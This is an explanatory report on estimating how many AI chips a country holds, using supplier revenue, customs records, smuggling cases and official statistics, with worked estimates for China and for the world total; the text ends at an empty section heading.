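# Counting a country's AI chips from production and supply-chain data

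## What it means to count a country's AI chips

Chip accounting means estimating how many AI chips a country holds on a given date and their total computing capacity. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend. No public register of these chips exists, so analysts estimate the number from company accounts, customs declarations, factory capacity, smuggling cases and, where owners allow it, inspections of the machines.

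Chips are easier to count than most of what goes into AI. Each new chip has to be made in one of a handful of factories, and its price is recorded in someone's accounts, whereas anyone with access to a program or a trained model can copy it in minutes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates chip sales in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The price list behind those estimates gives $25,000 for an H100 and a little under $3,000 for Google's smaller TPU v5e.

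### From design to scrap

Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips accounted for over 60% of that capacity in early 2026. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer and produces a set of files that describe the physical layout of the circuits, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. For counting chips, the useful record at the design step is financial. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products and has disclosed total shipments for two chip generations. Amazon discloses much less about its Trainium chips, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimates for them.

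The design files go to a chip factory, or fab, which builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon usually 300 millimeters across. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the world's AI chips. Huawei, which US export rules cut off from TSMC, depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. A fab logs every wafer it starts and invoices its customers for them, but it keeps those logs private, so outsiders see only revenue and statements about capacity.

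Each finished wafer holds many copies of the processor. The fab or a contractor cuts the wafer into individual dies and tests them, and some fail. The share that works is the yield, which is needed to convert a number of wafers into a number of chips. The exact yield is in the test records, but manufacturers treat it as a trade secret.

A processor die needs memory close by to feed it data, so manufacturers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Their sales figures are the main public data on it, so Epoch AI measures HBM consumption in dollars rather than in wafers, as it does for the other scarce inputs.

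Advanced packaging then joins the dies and the memory into one unit, the finished AI chip. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process it calls CoWoS. Outside China, almost all of this packaging happens in Taiwan. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, Epoch AI relies on this concentration when it uses customs records to estimate which countries the chips end up in. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns wafers and memory to the quarter in which a manufacturer consumed them, which is earlier than the quarter in which the chip was sold. An analyst who compares component use with chip sales without allowing for this delay will count unfinished chips as missing.

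After packaging, companies such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro mount the chips in servers, often eight to a machine, and from then on the goods that cross borders are mostly servers. Serial numbers, invoices and customs declarations record them. Customs declarations can be checked because the exporting and importing countries each record the shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but part of it could also arise if the two customs offices classify goods or assign their origin differently.

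Most servers end up in large data centers, which need building permits, grid connections and cooling equipment that outsiders can often see. A visible site can support an estimate even in a country that publishes little. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

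The last step is the least documented. Owners sell used chips to brokers or smaller cloud companies, strip them for parts or send them to recyclers. No small group of firms controls this trade, and a seller has little reason to tell the manufacturer where a chip went. World production is therefore much easier to establish than the current location of any particular chip.

### The chip balance

The count itself is a piece of bookkeeping, much like a warehouse inventory:

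Stock now = starting stock + domestic production + legal imports + smuggled arrivals − exports − permanent losses

- Starting stock: the chips already in the country on the day the account opens. If the account opens in 2022 this is a small number. If it opens on the day of some future agreement, it is nearly everything.
- Domestic production: finished, working chips that factories inside the country turn out after the opening date. A die made abroad but packaged at home belongs here, and an analyst who also enters it as an import has counted it twice.
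- Legal imports: chips that enter openly, alone or inside servers, with an export license where the supplier's government requires one.
- Smuggled arrivals: chips that enter in breach of export rules, typically after a declared buyer in a third country has passed them on.
- Exports: chips that leave the country for good, including used ones, whether or not anyone declared them.
- Permanent losses: chips that have failed beyond repair, gone to scrap or perished in some accident. A chip in a crate or a repair shop is still part of the stock.

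All six terms have to use the same unit, borders and dates. The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an Nvidia H100.

For example, Epoch AI used indictments and investigative reporting to gather evidence of chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025, totaling nearly 300,000 H100e. It estimated that this was roughly a quarter of what China had acquired through legal channels or domestic production, so those two sources therefore total about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, detected or not, is 660,000 H100e, which brings China's stock to about 1.9 million if exports and losses are zero. But the 90% interval for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the stock ranges from 1.5 million to 2.8 million across that interval if the other terms stay the same.

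A country's chip count also depends on which territory it includes. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak operations per second as an H100, so this stockpile equals nearly a third of the total calculated above. It counts toward China's total only if that total includes Hong Kong. Either choice is defensible, provided that the same rule applies to both imports and the stock.

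### Who wants the count

The people who enforce export controls have the most immediate use for a count of a country's AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers as of early 2026. An enforcement agency needs such figures to judge whether the controls work and to decide where to send its investigators. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, hopes the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's compute, and offers its own in *How Much Compute Does China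 Have?* in case the government does not.

Chip supply also matters for export licensing. Under a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, it is relevant whether a sale to China would take chips away from American customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the rule gives no method for determining this. IFP developed one using public information on inventories and production capacity, and found only weak evidence that selling existing H200 stocks at current prices would leave American customers with fewer chips.

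The other use is verifying an international agreement to limit AI. No such agreement exists, but people already use chip counts to argue about one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow its most advanced AI development at tolerable risk because it has about nine times as much AI computing capacity as China. If China had twice the capacity that outsiders believe it has, the ratio would be about four and a half to one, and the argument would be weaker.

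Verification also requires a more accurate count than enforcement does. An official who wants to know whether smuggling is a serious problem can use an estimate that is off by a third, but a party to an agreement worries about the absolute number of chips the other side might have kept back. If the estimate for a stock of 2 million H100e is off by 10%, the error is 200,000 H100e, which could conceal a system nearly as large as a leading supercomputer, by Tavenner's comparison.

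### Full, partial and no cooperation

The accuracy of the count depends above all on who opens their records. Under full cooperation, the country declares its chips, while its companies and their foreign suppliers hand over production and sales data. Inspectors may enter factories and data centers, so they can compare the stock that the balance implies with the stock they find on the racks. The difference is the unaccounted quantity, which needs an explanation.

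A government might cooperate partially by declaring its civilian data centers but not its military ones, or by admitting inspectors to data centers but not to fabs. Supplier countries might also share their sales records while the country under examination shares nothing. In that case, the estimate of imports becomes fairly reliable, but domestic production and permanent losses remain guesswork.

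Without cooperation, analysts must rely on financial reports, trade statistics, satellite images, leaks and prosecutions. Anyone counting China's chips today is in nearly this position, although Nvidia's disclosures help with the chips that came from Nvidia. Epoch AI's sales estimates of January 2026 show the difference. Using a model of Nvidia's revenue, Epoch AI estimates that the company sold 550,503, 648,803 and 791,332 H100 and H200 chips in the first three quarters of 2024. (It leaves the numbers unrounded so that they can be added, and warns against reading them as precise.) For Huawei's Ascend 910B, it estimates 100,000 in each of the three quarters and describes the ranges around that figure as "relatively unprincipled due to lack of revenue model". Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who chart AI computing by country, treat their Chinese data as a lower bound because the data cover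 only verified systems and much of China's infrastructure is opaque.

### The size of the stock

In January 2026, the world total was more than 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them, which is about twice the average consumption of New York City. On May 21, 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You put the total at around 20 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Both figures cover chips delivered by the five big designers, including some still waiting for installation. They leave out smaller designers and don't subtract retired chips, though Epoch AI expects retirements to matter little while sales grow so fast.

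The total has certainly risen since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year as of November 2026. At that rate, 20 million H100e in May would become about 32 million by late November. But the total may have reached 20 million before May. Epoch AI equates its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e with roughly 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, which implies that the total had already passed 20 million by then. Growth from that date gives nearly 50 million. A reasonable extrapolation for the end of 2026 is therefore 30 to 50 million H100e, but no one has measured the total.

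When a stock multiplies by 2.6 in a year, more than three-fifths of it is less than a year old, so mistakes about chips sold in 2022 or 2023 soon have little effect on the total. Late data matter more, because a count that is three months out of date misses about a fifth of the capacity.

According to Epoch AI's figures of October 2026, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about seven to one, somewhat below the nine to one that Parrack uses. China's share by number of chips is higher, about 18%, as 何 reports, because it relies more on weaker chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with export rules, counts as only 0.15 H100e.

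Domestic production has done little to narrow the gap so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. A tenth of 30 to 50 million would give China 3 to 5 million H100e at the end of the year. ChinaTalk estimated about 2.7 million by adding up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and an allowance for capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. A count of chips inside China would exclude that rented capacity. A colleague who had not seen ChinaTalk's number estimated how much capacity China's AI workloads require and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but, as ChinaTalk concedes, both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

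## Choosing what to count and in which unit

Before collecting any data, an analyst has to decide which processors qualify as AI chips, whether to count chips or computing capacity, and which country to assign a chip to when it is installed in one country and its owner or user is in another. These decisions can change a country's total severalfold even when analysts agree on the evidence.

### Which chips qualify

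Many processors can run AI models, including the graphics cards in gaming computers, so every count needs a cutoff. One option is to count only the largest designers, as Epoch AI does for its world total. This omits little of the world's total but more of China's, because China has many small designers. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has supplied about 1.25 million chips and nine other Chinese companies about 1.2 million. Adding the nine nearly doubles the number of domestic chips but raises their total capacity by only 29%, from about 700,000 H100e to 904,000, because most of the added chips are weak. ChinaTalk left out at least two more companies, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, because it found no specifications for their chips.

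A count can also exclude chips below a minimum performance. A minimum of 0.2 H100e would exclude the H20 and, judging by average performance, the chips of seven of the nine smaller Chinese companies. On ChinaTalk's figures, that would remove 2.5 million of the 4.4 million chips that China bought legally or made itself, and 28% of their combined capacity.

A minimum also gives designers a reason to stay just below it. The US rules of October 2022 restricted chips by arithmetic performance and network bandwidth, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower networking. When the US tightened the rules a year later, Nvidia made the H20. An agreement that exempted small chips would encourage people to build many small chips instead. A low minimum is therefore safer, although it leaves more chips to track.

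### Converting chips to H100e

Inspectors can check a number of chips directly, because each chip is an object with a serial number. But a total that gives an H20 the same weight as an H100 is a poor guide to what a country can do with its chips. The H100e weights each chip by its speed:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this rating as the standard. "8-bit" refers to the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. Some older chips, such as Nvidia's A100, have no 8-bit format for fractional numbers, so analysts use the chips' rating for 8-bit whole numbers instead.

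Amazon's Trainium2, for example, peaks at 1,299 trillion operations per second, or 0.66 H100e (1,299 ÷ 1,979). Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of these chips by early 2026, which comes to about 920,000 H100e. *MI300X vs H100*, a comparison page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists AMD's MI300X at 2,615 trillion, or 1.32 H100e. The ratings below for the H20, A100 and GB200 are worked back from ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's conversions.

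| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 670,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 | 320,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 | 150,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | 1.32 | 76,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | about 5,000 | 2.53 | 40,000 |

An analyst should keep a separate count for each chip model and convert to H100 equivalents only at the end. Anyone with the separate counts can apply a different weighting later, which isn't possible from the converted total alone.

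### The H20 and the faults of H100e

The H20 shows how much the weighting matters. ChinaTalk, relying on Epoch AI's sales estimates, puts Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s up to April 2025. At 0.15 each, they come to 223,658 H100e. The H20 makes up about three-quarters of the AI chips that China bought legally, but just under half of their capacity.

Peak speed is a reasonable measure for training a model, which consists largely of big multiplications that keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Running a finished model, known as inference, has two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which also uses the arithmetic units heavily. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and rereads the model's parameters from memory for every token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this second stage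 involves only about one or two operations per byte read.

An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 590 operations per byte to reach its peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. In work that takes only two operations per byte, it performs 6.7 trillion per second, about a third of 1% of the peak. Such work is limited by memory speed, and the H20 has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models to users. If an H20 only matches an H100 at this work, China's H20s are worth 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times their total in H100e.

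The advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once. The operator can then process their requests as a batch, so each parameter read from memory serves many tokens. This raises the number of operations per byte, and at some point the H20's slow arithmetic becomes the limit. The right conversion factor therefore depends on how the chip is used.

H100e also doesn't account for the connections between chips. ChinaTalk's 116,423 H800s count as 116,423 H100e, although Nvidia deliberately slowed their networking. The ratings are theoretical peaks, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips perform as specified. Poor software can also make good hardware perform badly.

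### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published an alternative measure, the Inference Performance Index, on November 9, 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents it as a comparison that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI built the index because inference performance can improve much more than raw speed suggests, according to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

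The index uses Nvidia's GB300 as its unit and models agentic work, in which an AI model carries out long tasks in many steps. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a Nexithon Technologies blog post, reports that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on such work, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. It also reports that each chip in a server linking 72 chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of the same silicon in groups of eight, so an analyst using the index has to know the type of server as well as the chip.

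The choice of measure also affects the trend. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) compares that growth with 2.6× growth in 8-bit computing capacity. The inference index may raise the value of the H20 relative to the H100, but China's share of the world total could still fall if the United States has most of the newest systems.

Any inference measure depends on the test conditions its designers choose. Nexithon Technologies cites tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system by MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five, it produced about 800 tokens per second, or 161 per user. The system's capacity therefore depends on how long users are willing to wait.

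A simpler alternative is to add up memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read from memory. Epoch AI has done this for all the AI chips shipped. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, but the two chips have different memory, so Epoch AI had to model the changeover between them with a curve fitted to six public data points. Counting in H100e avoids this step because both chips have the same peak speed. That is a good reason to keep H100e as the standard unit, with a separate inference estimate wherever the H20 makes up much of the stock.

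### China's official figure

A total in operations per second means little without a sense of scale. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article points to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second). This is probably the speech that the agency's head, Liu Liehong, gave at the China Development Forum on March 23, 2026, covered in Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China's AI surge* (2026). A vice minister of industry had already given the same total in January, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026).

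The agency's annual report on digital development, published on June 8, 2026, gives the figure's precision as FP16, meaning 16-bit operations, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026). An H100 performs about 990 trillion of these per second, half its 8-bit speed. Dividing 1,590,000 petaflops by that rate gives 1.6 million H100s. An analyst who assumed 8-bit operations would get 0.8 million.

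The 16-bit result is fairly close to the 1.9 million H100e that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the same date, while the 8-bit result is less than half that figure. The 16-bit agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The conversion assumes that China's chips, like the H100, work twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Manufacturers also advertise higher peak speeds that apply only when many of the numbers being processed are zero, and if operators reported those speeds, the true total would be lower. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to report them.

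Later figures suggest how officials arrive at the total. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March 2026, of which a national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million. Officials presumably took the remainder, more than a quarter, from other reports. For the end of June, Xinhua (2026) gave 2,185 exaflops, or 2.185 million petaflops, again at 16-bit precision and up 177% in a year. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gave 788 exaflops for June 2025, which matches that growth rate, so the 2025 figure almost certainly uses the same precision.

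The official total therefore doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase equal to about 810,000 H100s, even though sales of the H20 had stopped in April. New domestic chips, smuggled chips and the installation of earlier purchases could all have contributed. More complete reporting could also have raised the total, even if no chips were added.

### Location, ownership and use

The official figure and the chip balance both assign chips to the country where they are. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much computing capacity exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions, and the answers can differ greatly. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI, for example, used an estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly as much as China's entire estimated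 stock, but cloud companies owned virtually all of the capacity OpenAI used.

A chip can also be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a company from a third. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a large computing project with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, they count as Malaysia's by location, the United States' by ownership and China's by use.

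ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1,026,000 H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That exceeds its estimate for any single source of chips inside China, including domestic production. ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of the results. The inputs included known projects in Southeast Asia, where the Johor cluster was the largest uncertainty, and data centers elsewhere that appear in tender documents and other reports. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals, but it had little evidence for how large the multiplier should be. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves companies based in China, and none would answer.

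People also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk says that delays over long distances probably rule out large-scale training. A reader replied that Chinese law is a bigger obstacle because it restricts sending users' data abroad. The reader seems right about delays, because a training run inside one data center depends on the connections within that building and hardly at all on the distance to the customer. Delays would be a serious problem if the customer tried to split one run between Malaysia and China.

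A company that rents chips can train a model in Johor, Malaysia, and copy the result home, but it can't move the chips, and their owner can end the service. Rented capacity belongs in the count for an export-control office that wants to limit what Chinese developers can build, because a model trained in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in China. The office may have little power over that capacity, though, since no chip enters China. ChinaTalk describes controls on remote access as weak to nonexistent. It favors a rule the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that would make cloud companies identify their customers.

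A treaty would have more reason to count by location. A government can admit inspectors only to its own territory, and if the treaty collapsed, it would keep the chips there but could lose access to those it rented elsewhere. Counting by location, Malaysia would declare the Johor chips. But if Malaysia had not joined the treaty, China could respect a limit at home and rent as many chips as it liked in Johor. The parties could close this gap by also declaring large foreign rentals, in a separate account to avoid counting the same chips twice in the world total.

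## Counting chips from suppliers' sales and shipment records

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it sells. An analyst can estimate that number by dividing Nvidia's chip revenue by the average price of a chip. Most of the work is in separating chip revenue from its other revenue and finding out what customers actually pay.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-center division, which sells all the company's mainstream AI chips. The division also sells networking equipment, such as the cables and switches that connect the chips. Subtracting networking revenue leaves what Nvidia calls compute revenue, which was $111.0 billion out of $131.4 billion from February to October 2025. A small part of compute revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of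 it as hardware sales.

The next step is to split the hardware revenue by chip model. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives tell investors roughly how each product is selling. They said that Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI collects these remarks and estimates the rest.

Prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional comments by Nvidia. They vary partly because some customers buy bare chips and others buy complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than the chips inside it. Most servers come from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, so Nvidia earns that extra money on only a minority of its chips. Outsiders don't know the exact share, so Epoch AI gives each price a range wide enough to allow for the uncertainty.

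For example, Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $39 billion in the quarter from February to April 2025, the last in which it sold the H20 to China. This figure comes from the following quarter's revenue, which Nvidia (2025) reported as $41.1 billion, an increase of 5%. H20 sales from February to April were $4.6 billion, or about 13% of compute revenue, so compute revenue was about $35 billion. Without software and cloud services, that is $34 billion. Blackwell accounted for about $24 billion and the H20 for $4.6 billion, so the other $5.4 billion came from the H100 and H200.

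| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips (range) | Chips (central estimate) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 570,000–730,000 | 650,000 | 1,630,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.4 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 180,000–245,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 350,000–460,000 | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | $34 billion | | 1.1–1.4 million | 1.26 million | 1.9 million |

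The range for the total assumes that all three prices are too high or too low together, because a wrong guess about how many chips Nvidia sells in complete servers would push them all in the same direction. A simulation that drew each price independently would give a narrower range, because some errors would cancel out.

Mistakes in the split between chip models also affect the result. At these prices, a billion dollars bought about 68,000 H100e in Blackwell chips, 39,000 in H100s and H200s, or 13,000 in H20s.

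### The check against Nvidia's figures

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding sales to China. His slide gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because it counted the two dies in each chip separately, so an analyst who missed the small print would have doubled the number of Blackwell chips.

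Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15% too few. These errors nearly cancel in the total chip count, 6.84 million against 7 million, but the model's estimate of total capacity is about 7% too low because each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e.

Only the Blackwell result is a real test of the method. Epoch AI already knew Huang's Hopper figures when it set its Hopper prices, and it raised some of those prices partly because of his figures. Huang had put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimated $126 billion, which at $25,000 per chip would mean about 5 million chips, a quarter more than Huang's 4 million.

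The model's 2.54 million Blackwell chips contain only 5.1 million dies, a shortfall too large for rounding to explain. Epoch AI suggests that it may have set the price too high, underestimated sales of cheaper Blackwell versions or assigned too much revenue to Hopper. If price were the only error, the true average price would be about 15% lower than the estimate. Nvidia also said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 racks a week, each with 72 Blackwell chips. A full quarter at that rate would come to about 900,000 chips, well above the 650,000 in the table. Installations were still speeding up during the quarter, which accounts for some of the difference, but the comparison also suggests that the model's figure is low.

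### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors, so the AI chip portion has to be estimated. AMD said its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate their share of revenue in each quarter. The estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is 40–53%, so AI chip revenue is already uncertain before anyone divides it by a price to estimate the number of chips.

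Google has mostly kept its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, so it has no chip sales to report. But it buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and publishes its revenue. In 2025, Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion. Custom AI chips made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of it to Google. For 2024, Epoch AI could directly subtract the spending of the other main customer, Meta. Meta had to disclose that figure, about $987 million, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on its board.

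No one publishes TPU prices either, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the die, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

Price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%, the two ends of Epoch AI's range. The mix of models affects the chip count even more. Google's $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the small v6e at $4,100 each, or 1 million of the v7 at $12,000. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate the mix.

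Amazon rents out its Trainium chips, so it has no chip sales to report either. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) therefore starts from two data-center campuses that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic. It uses satellite data and company statements to estimate that the campuses held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Assuming that this was about half of the total, it puts the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The central estimate was 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later disclosed, and even the bottom of the range was too high.

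Both inputs were wrong. Epoch AI now puts the two campuses at about 1 million chips, which would be almost three-quarters of Amazon's total. The error was much larger than the 15% error for Blackwell, for which Epoch AI had Nvidia's accounts.

### From sales to countries

A supplier's accounts show which customer paid for the chips, but the chips may end up in a different country from that customer. Nvidia often sells to server makers and distributors, and it records the revenue when it delivers to them. A server maker in Taiwan might put the chips into machines for an American cloud company, which might install them in Malaysia. Sorting revenue by the buyer's billing address would assign those chips to Taiwan.

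Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a case where the chips' declared destination is in doubt. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion or more, and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them. Sales records alone could not have shown whether the other 50,000 or so were in Southeast Asia or China. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

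Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates tries to attribute chips sold through intermediaries to their eventual owners. It starts from Nvidia's statements that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-center revenue, including purchases made through server makers. Epoch AI then uses analysts' estimates to divide this share among the companies, attributing 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue through 2024 to Microsoft and 11% to Meta. It compares the results with each company's reported spending on equipment and buildings.

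Large customers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is bigger than their share of the revenue. If they account for a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, a dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. If they have half the market and a discount of 5–10%, a dollar buys them 3–6% more chips.

Epoch AI used power capacity to estimate the number of chips at CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, including the equipment around it. Epoch AI adjusted this figure for newer chips, then divided CoreWeave's 2025 power capacity by it.

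Roughly a quarter of the computing capacity Nvidia has supplied still has no identified owner. Nvidia supplied over 60% of a world stock of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the unidentified quarter was at least 3 million H100e, more than China's entire estimated stock. Most of it probably belongs to smaller cloud companies around the world, but a gap this large means many chips could change hands unnoticed.

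Sales to these less familiar customers are also growing faster. secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's accounts, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), lists data-center revenue of $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else. Revenue from everyone else rose 195% in a year, compared with 110% for data-center revenue as a whole.

Bookkeeping mistakes can distort a count as much as missing evidence. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that its ownership data included some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and once under unidentified owners. The mistake added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total until Epoch AI corrected it in April 2026.

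### China's legal imports

China's legal imports are easier to count, because an analyst can assign nearly all sales of Nvidia's special models for China to that country without tracing each buyer. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate purchases of each model:

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
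| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | until April 2025 | 32,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1.97 million | 463,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e and attributes most of the uncertainty to the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought 10–20% of all A100s, a range that changes the total by only about 20,000 H100e in either direction. The H20 probably adds at least as much uncertainty, because Epoch AI's range for its 2024 price, $10,000 to $15,000, changes the total by about 40,000 H100e.

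The evidence for the other models also varies in quality. Nvidia never reported A800 or H800 revenue, so Epoch AI inferred those sales from China's share of data-center revenue, about 19% at the time. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022, so the A100 figure may leave out chips from 2020 and 2021. Epoch AI is also unsure whether AMD ever shipped the MI308X in large numbers, but removing that chip would lower the total by only 5%.

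Not every H20 went to China. In the quarter after the April 2025 ban, Nvidia reported no H20 sales to Chinese customers but about $650 million in unrestricted H20 sales. At $11,400 each, that is 57,000 chips, or fewer than 9,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that, with legal sales to China halted, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of computing capacity.

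### H200 sales under license

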